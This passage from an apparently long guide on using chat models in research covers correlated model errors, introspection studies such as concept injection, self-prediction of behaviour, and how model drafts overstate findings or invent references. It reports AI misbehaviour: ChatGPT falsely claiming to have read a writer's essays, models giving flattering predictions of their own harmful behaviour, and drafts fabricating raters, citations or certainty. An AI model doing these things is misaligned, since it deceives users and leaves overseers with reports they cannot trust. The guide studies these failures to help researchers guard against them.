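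They scored shared failure on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. The pairs whose writing had most in common averaged 0.167, and those with least in common averaged 0.086. Similarity of meaning was no use on its own, as the averages were 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Two models that express different ideas may still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of dissimilar models gives better answers, and even their least similar pairs shared more failures than chance predicts. (Their scores aren't the r in the formula either.)

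In all these studies the models answered neutral test questions. If a researcher pastes the same enthusiastic draft into five chats, her own opinion becomes another shared cause of error, and the models' replies could be more strongly correlated than any of these results suggest. She would do better to ask one or two models a question that doesn't reveal her opinion, and spend the remaining time finding out how often they are right. Disagreement between models is still useful, because at least one must be wrong and the reasons they give may show her what to check.

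### Models checking a physics paper

Some researchers ask models to check each other's work instead of having them vote. The physicist Steve Hsu did this for a paper in *Physics Letters B* that he said was based on an original idea from GPT-5. In a separate paper about the method, he described how one copy of a model proposed each step and other copies, or other models, verified it. He reported that this reduced errors but didn't eliminate them, so an expert still had to review the result.

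The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim went over the paper and concluded that the idea was wrong. Woit, in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, summarises Oppenheim as saying that the paper is nonsense. One commenter on Woit's post objected more precisely that the paper claims to show one thing but uses criteria for showing another. Another, who signed as Sabine and had not read the paper in detail, thought "nonsense" was somewhat harsh and not what Oppenheim meant.

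If the objection is correct, checking each step would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since the algebra can be right while the test measures something else. A model asked to verify a derivation may never consider whether another test was needed, because the derivation comes with one already chosen. Kim and colleagues found a related weakness in models used to grade other models, which gave weaker models too much credit because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. Human checking was no guarantee either, since Hsu's paper had passed peer review.

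A blind question could have been a better check here. Someone could ask a fresh model, without showing it the paper, which condition a theory must meet to have the property in question, and then compare its answer with the condition the paper uses. A mismatch wouldn't prove the paper wrong, but a physicist would know to examine that condition.

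## When the model's own output is what the research studies

The researcher's thesis is about chat models, so what a chat model writes for her can be data as well as opinion. A transcript is direct evidence that a model produces certain text under certain conditions. If the text describes the model, it is evidence that the description is true only if she has some reason to think the model would have written something else had the description been false.

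In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It called the first one "stunning". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and praised lines that she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use the exchange to argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning, and that saying so does not endorse them. A sentence has to mean something before it can be false. The transcript is good data for someone studying ChatGPT because it records a false claim about the system's own activity, but that claim was worthless to Guinzburg, who wanted to know whether it had read her work.

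### Why a model's account of itself is convincing

A model can write a good account of itself without access to its own workings. Its training text includes research papers, journalism and fiction about language models, so it can explain why a model hedges as readily as it explains other subjects. That text also includes many people's descriptions of their own thoughts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the account was most likely an imitation of how people talk about writing.

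Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that even a correct self-description may come from this training. A model can accurately call itself "a transformer-based language model" without having examined anything. The researcher supplied a third source herself when she explained her thesis before asking about it. The model's account of its hedging may restate her theory in the first person.

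The confusion gets worse if the model under study also drafts the paper. It might write in the discussion section that "the model hedges when several answers compete". A reader who has just seen a table of the model's answers could easily mistake this for another observation, though nobody has measured any competition between answers.

### The researcher's count

Suppose the researcher now asks the model 400 factual questions and has it mark each answer "sure" or "unsure". She also builds a simple predictor, a program trained on the model's past mistakes with other questions. It sees only the text of each new question, and it flags the 100 that look most likely to go wrong. (All the figures are invented.)

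| Group of questions | Number | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "unsure" | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Model says "sure" | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Predictor flags the question | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Predictor does not flag it | 300 | 47 | 16% |

The first two rows support her thesis. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million such counts, so when this model answers this kind of question, a user can treat "unsure" as a warning, whatever causes the model to write it.

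The last two rows show why the count doesn't establish the model's explanation, that an internal signal leads to the hedged wording. The predictor has no access to the model's internal state or its answers, yet its flags warn of errors nearly as well as the model's hedges do. It might have learnt that the model tends to get questions about minor prizewinners and exact dates wrong. The table is consistent with the model hedging in the same way, by recognising a type of question, and also with it using an internal signal that happens to track the same difficulty.

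The model's three paragraphs add nothing to either result, since it wrote them before she had counted anything.

### Questions of equal apparent difficulty

To tell the two explanations apart, she can check whether "unsure" still predicts error among questions that look equally hard. Suppose she picks 200 new questions, each with a 25% chance of a wrong answer according to the predictor, and the model says "unsure" on 80 of them. Here are two results she might get.

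| Result | Wrong when "unsure" (80 questions) | Wrong when "sure" (120 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" adds nothing | 20 (25%) | 30 (25%) |
| "Unsure" still predicts error | 32 (40%) | 18 (15%) |

With questions of mixed difficulty she can get the same comparison from a regression:

P(wrong) = σ(β₀ + β_U × unsure + β_D × difficulty)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The variable "unsure" is 1 if the model outputs that word and 0 otherwise, and difficulty is the predictor's score. β_U measures how much the "unsure" output adds to the prediction of error after accounting for difficulty. In the first row of the table, β_U is 0. In the second, the odds of error are 3.8 times as high when the model outputs "unsure", so β_U is ln(3.8), or about 1.33.

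The second result would show that "unsure" carries information the predictor missed, but that could still be because the predictor was crude. A better program, or a person who knows the subject, might be able to tell from the questions alone which are harder. The answers may also contain clues, such as an odd-looking name, so she should also try a predictor that sees them. The case for an internal signal gets stronger as better outside predictors fail to match "unsure".

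In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions to four models and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer as a measure of its confidence. They then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. They controlled for each question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs with the options shuffled, and for its topic, its wording and how easily a search could find relevant information. A model's earlier confidence still predicted when it would abstain, with an effect roughly ten times larger than those of the other factors.

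The researchers then intervened in one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, by changing its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Shifting these towards the pattern typical of confident answers made the model abstain less often, and shifting them the other way made it abstain more often. The questions hadn't changed, so this result is hard to explain if the model only recognises hard-looking questions.

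That is fairly good evidence that models have an internal confidence signal and use it, but it leaves open whether the word "unsure" conveys that signal well. In the same study, the confidence models stated in words also helped predict abstention, but it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of what models' numerical self-reports measure, cites one study which found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it answers and keeps it until asked, and another which found that verbal hedges don't faithfully convey a model's uncertainty. Both findings can be true if the signal exists but the model's wording conveys it poorly.

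### When a self-report counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan proposed a modest standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state caused the report. The elephant poem fails because nothing suggests that the six steps caused the description of them. But they accepted another case, in which Gemini had to judge its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants, looked at how wild the sentence was and then said whether its temperature was high or low. The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the report, so the causal chain was complete.

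Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could do this. They compare it to taking a sleeping man's temperature and showing him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, but so can everyone else in the room. Their stricter definition requires introspection to give a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation.

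They also tested the temperature reports on four newer models, which nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own sentences no better than chance, and no better than they judged other models' sentences. Comșa and Shanahan had offered their case to clarify a concept and had said that the reports weren't always accurate, so these results don't refute their definition. But a researcher who wants to use self-reports as evidence needs the stricter definition. If an outsider can judge the output equally well, she can use the outsider's judgement instead, which isn't shaped by the model's training in how to describe itself.

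The text-only predictor in the running example is a simple outside check of this sort. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied the same kind of check to published claims. In one earlier study, models had to predict whether their training or a contradicting statement in the prompt influenced them more, for example on whether the capital of France is Paris or Rome. The right answers came from measurements of the models' internal states, so success looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only a pair of words from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". On one of the two labels, the classifiers scored 50% where a Llama model scored 46%, and 57% where a Gemma model scored 48%. The models' success therefore didn't require access to their own states, though this result doesn't show that they had none.

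### Changing the internal state and asking about it

An experimenter who alters a model's internal state knows what a truthful report of that state should contain. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used this idea in a method called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and kept the difference as the pattern for "dust". He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

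At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions, which rules out a general bias toward yes as the explanation.

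These figures imply a likelihood ratio of at least 0.20 / 0.03, or nearly 7, for such a report, because no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Few statements by a model about itself have a measured record of accuracy like this, and this record covers only whether an injected thought is present and what it is about. Claude also described some injections as "overly intense" or as standing out unnaturally, and Lindsey warns that such details may be invented. The record is also specific to one model and its training. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

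Singh and colleagues question whether the model detects an injected thought or only that something is odd. In the original task the two always occurred together, so detecting either could explain the success. They added trials that left the activations unaltered but included "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. Outsiders can't alter Claude's activations, so the team tested two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. Both reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they also labelled many of the new trials as injected thoughts. When the team added an answer option for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

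This is a fair objection to the phrase "introspective awareness", but a weaker one to the basic result. Lindsey's model reported something that depended on its internal state, and it often got the concept right. In a separate experiment, his models could copy a sentence while naming a concept he had injected over the same words, so they weren't confusing the injection with the text. The open models might also be worse at the task than Claude. Neither experiment shows that a model has a representation *of* its own state, and Lindsey acknowledges this. Singh and colleagues point out that a one-line program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and it would be right every time.

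In July 2026, another team at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a more detailed account of which internal states a model can report. The team looked for representations that, averaged over many contexts, make a model more likely to say a particular word now or later. They call the set of these representations the J-space. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They read "Soccer" from its activations just before it answered. When they replaced the representation of soccer with that of rugby, Claude answered "Rugby".

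Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the substitute into the model's five most probable answers on 88% of trials. The team then split Claude's full representation of each concept in two. Swapping the J-space part, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, succeeded on 59% of trials, while swapping the rest succeeded on 5%. Some connection to what the model says was bound to appear, because the team had defined the J-space by its effect on words. The gap between 59% and 5% is more informative, since it suggests that most of what a model represents about a concept has little influence on what it can report.

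The team also studied false reports by making Claude begin its reply as if it had detected an injected thought. The word it was then most likely to name was "elephant", which was also active in the J-space while Claude read the prompt. So a report can be false about an injection and still reflect something internal.

This research supports a narrow kind of self-report. A model asked what word it has in mind can often answer from its internal state, but the researcher's model gave her a causal theory of its own behaviour over many questions, which is a very different kind of report. Good prose isn't a sign that the model used the J-space either, since Anthropic's summary of the work says that Claude still interacted normally when the team prevented it from using the J-space, though it lost its more complex abilities. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) based their outside commentary, *Does Claude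 possess a conscious global workspace?*, on several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, during which the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their queries. Those discussions probably improved the report, but the commentary isn't an independent replication.

### Reports of experience

Claims to have experiences are harder to assess, because nobody can inject an experience and see whether the model reports it. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Gemini 2.0 Flash claimed an experience in 66% of trials, and the other six models did so in 96–100%.

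The team compared this with three other conditions: writing about Roman history, generating ideas about consciousness, and no preparation. In these conditions, six of the models almost never claimed an experience, but Claude 4 Opus did so in 82%, 22% and 100% of trials respectively.

Berg and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.3 70B claims to be conscious because it is role-playing, continuing a mystical tone it picked up from the prompt. They suppressed or amplified some internal features that seemed to be associated with deception and role play. If the claims were role play, suppressing these features should have made them rarer, but the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified. Its answers on a standard test of common misconceptions were also more truthful with the features suppressed (44%) than amplified (20%). The researchers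 suggest that, if anything, the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

This reply counts against the simplest role-play explanation. But a model could imitate human writing about inner life without treating it as role play, and then those features wouldn't be involved, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is also uneven, because only the "focus" prompt told models to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", which discourages the usual disclaimer that an AI has no experiences. Berg and colleagues also argue that different companies' models described the state in unusually similar terms, which would be surprising if each were making up its own story. That seems less surprising if the models learnt from much of the same writing about meditation.

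The result is solid data about what models write, and the team does not claim that the models are conscious. But a model's claim to have experiences is weak evidence that it has them if changing the prompt can move the frequency of such claims from 0% to 100%. Its denials are no better as evidence, because developers train models to give them.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Much research is only about what a model will do, and a model's self-report about that can be compared with its actual behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* for 12 model set-ups and nine kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations, then measured the correlation between its answers and the real rates, where 1 would mean perfect tracking and 0 would mean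 none.

| What they asked | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same model about "capable AI agents in general", shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |

The models' predictions about themselves seem to reflect something of how AI assistants behave in general, but very little of how each model differs from the others. In a test of how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for itself in every subject, whereas the average of other models' measured rates predicted moderately well where it would give way. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than when the same question was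 about AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better than smaller models at identifying their own tendencies.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different test. It measured whether an explanation of one model's answer helped a second model predict the first model's behaviour. Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from models of other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from models rereading their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, had it too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed. In one study it cites, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another,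 models' judgements of grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

Both results may be right. A model explaining an answer it has just given might draw on whatever produced that answer, but a model forecasting its general tendencies has no such source. The three paragraphs about hedging are closer to a forecast, because they describe a pattern across many questions the model had not been asked. I therefore expect them to contain the standard theory of AI assistants plus whatever the researcher told the model.

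### Simulated survey respondents

In another kind of study, the model stands in for people. A researcher describes an invented person by age, region and politics, has the model answer a survey as that person would, and repeats this with thousands of profiles. The answers are direct evidence about the model, but at most predictions of how people would answer.

These predictions can be good. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 profiles of real participants in American surveys, and its answers showed patterns similar to the participants' own. James Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's average ratings of social and political groups were close to those in a national survey, but that its answers varied less than people's and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. Both studies used models that are now old, but comparing simulated answers with those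 of real people is still the right method.

A simulation that reproduces a published finding may only be repeating it. The training text probably includes the paper, its press coverage and textbook accounts of it, so the model can produce the effect without any independent information about people. Suppose simulations reproduce 90% of published effects that are real and 80% of those that are not. A successful "replication" then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which would raise a 60% probability that the effect is real to only 63%. Replication with human participants is stronger evidence because a false effect usually fails to appear again.

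Adding more simulated respondents doesn't solve this. With 1,000 of them, the standard error on a result of 50% is 1.6 percentage points, but that describes uncertainty about the model's average answer, which can be far from the public's. A better test uses results that were unpublished when training ended, as the earlier work on survey experiments did. A researcher can also change a familiar experiment so that the theory predicts no effect or the opposite effect. If the simulated participants still produce the famous result, the model is probably repeating it from its training data.

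### Setting up a study of a model

The researcher should write the paper with a different model from the one she is studying, or with none. This keeps the subject's descriptions of itself out of the discussion section and makes it clearer to readers which sentences are data. A different model still won't be a neutral writer, because models share a general theory of AI assistants, and one from another company may well supply the same story about competing answers. She can draft the findings from her table and treat any mechanism the writing model adds as a hypothesis.

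The prompts that produce the data should leave out her thesis and her reason for asking. Whoever marks the answers, person or model, should not see the "sure" and "unsure" labels, because a marker who expects hedged answers to be wrong may judge a borderline one more harshly.

Some prompts have to reveal much of what the experiment is testing. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) states that the experimenter can inject thoughts and will do so on half of the trials. This explanation seems to help models notice injections, but it also gives them the words to report one. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, and only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. When a prompt has to reveal the idea, running the same prompt without the intervention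 shows how much of the result comes from the prompt alone.

A researcher should publish every transcript, with the model's version, settings and full prompts, because a few striking ones prove very little. If a model reports an injected thought in 2% of trials where nobody injected one, 200 such trials have a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of producing at least one false report. Lindsey labels some of his most striking examples as cherry-picked and gives the success rate alongside them, so readers can judge how typical they are.

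The study also needs conditions in which her thesis and its rivals predict different output. Lindsey's trials without an injection served this purpose, as did the prompts about being obsessed with a word. She can do something similar without access to the model's activations by giving it a short passage with each question. Half of the passages contain the answer, and the other half cover the same subject but omit it. If the model hedges because a question looks hard, it should hedge equally often in both conditions, since the questions are the same. If it hedges because it lacks a clear answer, it should hedge less when the passage contains one. Less hedging in that condition wouldn't prove that the model consults an inner state, because someone who read the passages could make the same prediction, but it could rule out the idea that the model reacts only to the type of question.

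## Keeping claims and sources accurate while a model drafts

Once the researcher has counted the errors, she may paste her notes into a model and ask for a discussion section. The draft can overstate what her notes support even if every number in it is right. For example, the model can change "This model was wrong more often when it answered 'unsure'" to "language models are less accurate when they are uncertain", which covers every model and every kind of uncertainty. It can also drop a "may", turn a correlation into a cause, or fill a gap in the notes with a plausible reason or reference. An author reading for style will easily miss such changes, because the new sentence often reads better than the old one.

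### Findings that become broader or more certain

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, mostly abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three kinds of broadening: from the people studied to a whole category of people, from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. In one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The summary changes the past tense to the present, and its new verb also turns an association into a cause.

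Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When the models were simply asked for a summary, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3's. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries of 100 full medical articles as in the summaries experts had written of the same articles for a journal's digest. A broad conclusion isn't always wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported it. But an author who wrote "was associated with" in her notes probably had a reason for choosing that wording.

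They tested their newest models in March 2025. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, ran a related test on more recent models, measuring how certain a claim sounds instead of how broad it is. Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings, and another model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. The share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty ranged from 37.5% to 64% across the five models. The models also rewrote the findings as news. Over both tasks, three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

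Larger models still had the problem. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. These figures depend on fine judgements, and the people who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another, so many of the changes must have been slight. The judging model's ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were, which made it a reasonable substitute for human judges.

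Telling the model to be careful is not enough. When Peters and Chin-Yee added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. Belem and colleagues had more success with three added instructions, including one to preserve certainty. The share of paraphrases that changed a claim's certainty fell from 51% to 40%. The remaining changes raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, which removes the bias on average, but each change is still an error. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero made broad conclusions less common in the first study but changes in certainty more common in the second.

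A model can change a claim even when asked to correct only the grammar. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had models edit essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". In its grammar edit, a Claude Haiku model dropped "perhaps" and wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, which reverses the student's reason. It also added a condition under which the country would be ready. The prompts in these tests usually included an expert's comments on the essay, so the model may have been responding partly to those comments.

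It is harder to tell how many such changes reach print. Cokyasar found a drop in words such as *may* in engineering abstracts, but not in the articles themselves. In a sample of 12,866 full texts, the change in these softening words after the release of ChatGPT was within the range of chance (up 2%, with a margin from −2% to +7%). Strengthening words rose by 16.5%, and words that models tend to overuse nearly doubled. *SciZoom* (2026) reports a 22.8% fall in hedging words in machine-learning abstracts, with almost no change in assertive ones. We can't tell from word counts whether a particular claim was too strong, but they suggest that an author should check her abstract especially carefully, because many readers will see nothing else.

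### Invented details and references

A model asked for a complete section will usually write one, even from incomplete notes. If the notes don't record who marked the answers, the draft may mention two independent raters because many papers have them. Plans are also a poor source for such details. In *Science at LLM Speed*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a project in which AI agents analysed recordings of a band's improvisations. He had warned in his written method against dividing the music at fixed ninety-second boundaries, but the agents' code did so anyway, and nothing alerted him. A methods section drafted from that plan would have described an analysis that never took place, so the code and logs are safer sources.

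A reference may cite a work that does not exist, or a real work that does not support the sentence. Early chat models often invented references. *AI-assisted peer review* cites a test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Current products can search for papers, and authors can delete bad references, so audits of finished papers are a better guide to the errors that remain.

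Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from papers in four large collections. Some titles had always failed to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the excess over the rate before chat models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. If those trends continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025, though this is a statistical estimate and not a count of confirmed cases. The unmatched references were spread thinly over many papers, so a few can turn up in a paper that otherwise looks sound.

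Peer review removes few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85% of those references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where each had passed three to five reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified nearly 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

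Conferences have started to punish fabricated references. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, screened references with software and rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication without full review. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, found citations to non-existent works in over 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026.

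A reference to a real but irrelevant paper is harder to catch, because a search for the title will find it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested models on unsolved biomedical questions and used two models, one of which was also among those tested, to judge whether each real citation supported the claim beside it. The two judges rated 15.9% and 10.6% of these citations as not supporting the claim. One judge rated only about 37% as fully supporting it and most of the rest as partially supporting it. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so some of the missing support may have been in the body of the paper. An author has to open the paper to check whether it supports the claim.

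Agreement between models is more useful for checking citations than for judging a thesis. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Three models will rarely invent the same title because there are so many possible ones. But their agreement shows only that the paper exists, and looking it up is a faster way to check that.

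### Whether the draft changes the author's mind

A draft may also affect what its author believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people online to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the team had set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and participants' own answers in a survey afterwards.

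This probably applies only in part to a researcher. She has worked on her thesis for months and has data, and a model is more likely to push her towards her thesis than away from it. The greater risk is that she becomes surer of it, as can also happen in conversation, or drifts towards the broader version in the draft. She is most easily swayed on side questions where she had no firm view, such as why the model hedges.

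Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a model. Among those who had it write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people without a model. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one. The experiment measured the essays' stance rather than the writers' opinions, and participants chose how heavily to use the model, so people with weak opinions may have relied on it more. The heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else, so an author's satisfaction with a draft is a poor sign that it says what they think.

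### Listing the claims first

The researcher can guard against most of these problems by deciding what she wants to claim before she sees any draft.

1. She lists every claim the section will make, in the strongest wording her evidence allows, and puts the evidence next to it. For a published source, this means the passage she has read.
2. She gives the model the list and tells it to write from nothing else, leaving a marked gap wherever it needs more.
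3. She goes through the draft one sentence at a time and matches each claim to an item on the list. Then she goes through the list and checks that every item is in the draft, since a missing limitation leaves no sentence to question.
4. She marks each claim as coming from her data, from a source she has read, from her own reasoning or from the model alone.
5. She removes the claims that come from the model alone, or investigates them.

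She should write the list herself, because if the model drafts it, no later comparison will catch the errors in it. The hardest label to apply honestly is "my own reasoning", since an idea from last week's chat can feel like hers. If she can't defend a claim without going back to the model, it belongs under "model alone".

References need the same treatment. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* recommends checking that the work exists, that its authors, title and venue match, and that its identifier leads to the right paper. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* adds that authors should read the source for the specific claim and keep a record of the check. A list of checked references makes it easy to spot any others in the draft.

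### The list applied to one paragraph

For the main result of her paper on hedging, the researcher writes this list.

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model got 40 of its 100 "unsure" answers wrong, and 45 of its 300 "sure" answers. | Her count |
| 2 | One person marked the answers without seeing the labels. | Study log |
| 3 | A predictor that saw only the questions flagged 100 of them, and the model got 38 of those wrong. | Her count |
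| 4 | The labels may therefore reflect the type of question, not an internal signal. | Reasoning from 1 and 3 |
| 5 | In another model, changing an internal confidence signal changed how often it abstained. | Kumaran and colleagues, which she has read |

Suppose the model returns this paragraph (also invented):

> We asked a chat model 400 factual questions, and two raters marked the answers without seeing its labels. Language models are less accurate when they express uncertainty, with an error rate of 40%, compared with 15% when they don't. This is because hard questions produce competing answers, which lead to hedged wording. Kumaran and colleagues also showed that models hedge when their internal confidence is low. Users should therefore check any answer that a model hedges.

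She compares it with her list.

| Claim in the draft | Where it comes from | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters marked the answers. | Model alone; her log shows one | Corrects it |
| Language models are less accurate when they express uncertainty. | Her data, but much broader | Limits it to this model and these labels |
| Competing answers cause hedging. | Model alone | Removes it, or tests it |
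| Kumaran and colleagues showed that models hedge when confidence is low. | A source she has read, but the main result concerned abstaining | Restates what they found |
| Users should check hedged answers. | Model alone | Investigates it |

She checks the draft against the list and finds that items 3 and 4 are missing. They were the main reason to doubt the explanation about competing answers, and the draft reads more smoothly without them.

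The advice to users turns out to be worth investigating. The model made 85 errors, and 45 of them were in answers it had labelled "sure", so someone who checked only the hedged answers would miss more than half of the errors. She rewrites the paragraph:

We asked one chat model 400 factual questions and had it label each answer "sure" or "unsure". One of us marked the answers without seeing the labels. The model got 40 of its 100 "unsure" answers wrong, and 45 of its 300 "sure" answers. A program that saw only the questions flagged 100 of them, and the model got 38 of those wrong, so the labels may reflect the type of question rather than an internal signal. Kumaran and colleagues found that changing such a signal in another model changed how often it abstained, but we did not test for one. For this model and these questions, "unsure" is a useful warning, but more than half of the errors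 were in answers labelled "sure".

### How much checking is worth the time

All this can take up the time the model was supposed to save. A paper of 6,000 words has perhaps 250 sentences, and at a minute each the comparison takes about four hours, on top of writing the list. Meiklejohn found something similar in his project, where it became easy to produce the next result but not to establish what it meant.

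Some of that work isn't extra, since an author has to know what her evidence is and read the papers she cites however she writes. She may also have time to spare. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* describes a study in which authors who adopted language models went on to publish 30% to 80% faster than those who did not. The same study found that complex writing, once a sign that a paper was likely to be published, no longer was. But for a short, dense passage like the one above, the objection may be right, because in the time it takes her to list the claims for six sentences, she could have written the sentences.

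She can save time by checking less where a mistake would matter less. A cover letter or a draft that only she will read needs just an ordinary read-through. If she wrote the text herself and wants only the grammar corrected, she can use a program that highlights every change and read only the changes. That would have exposed the missing "perhaps". She can also ask a model to point out sentences that sound more certain than her list, but it may miss some. She should still do the full comparison for the abstract, the results, the conclusions, any recommendation and every reference.

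Later rounds of editing need checking too. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times in a row, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. She should compare the final text with her list rather than with the previous draft, because small changes can look harmless when each draft is compared only with the one before it.

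## Tests that tell evidence from fluency

The researcher can use the claim list to keep her draft faithful to her evidence, but that evidence may still be too weak to support her thesis. If she asks a model whether the paper supports its thesis and gets a yes, she can test either the answer or the thesis. To test the answer, she changes the model's input and checks whether the answer changes when it should. To test the thesis, she can record a prediction before collecting data, rerun her code, or ask someone who knows the subject to look for mistakes.

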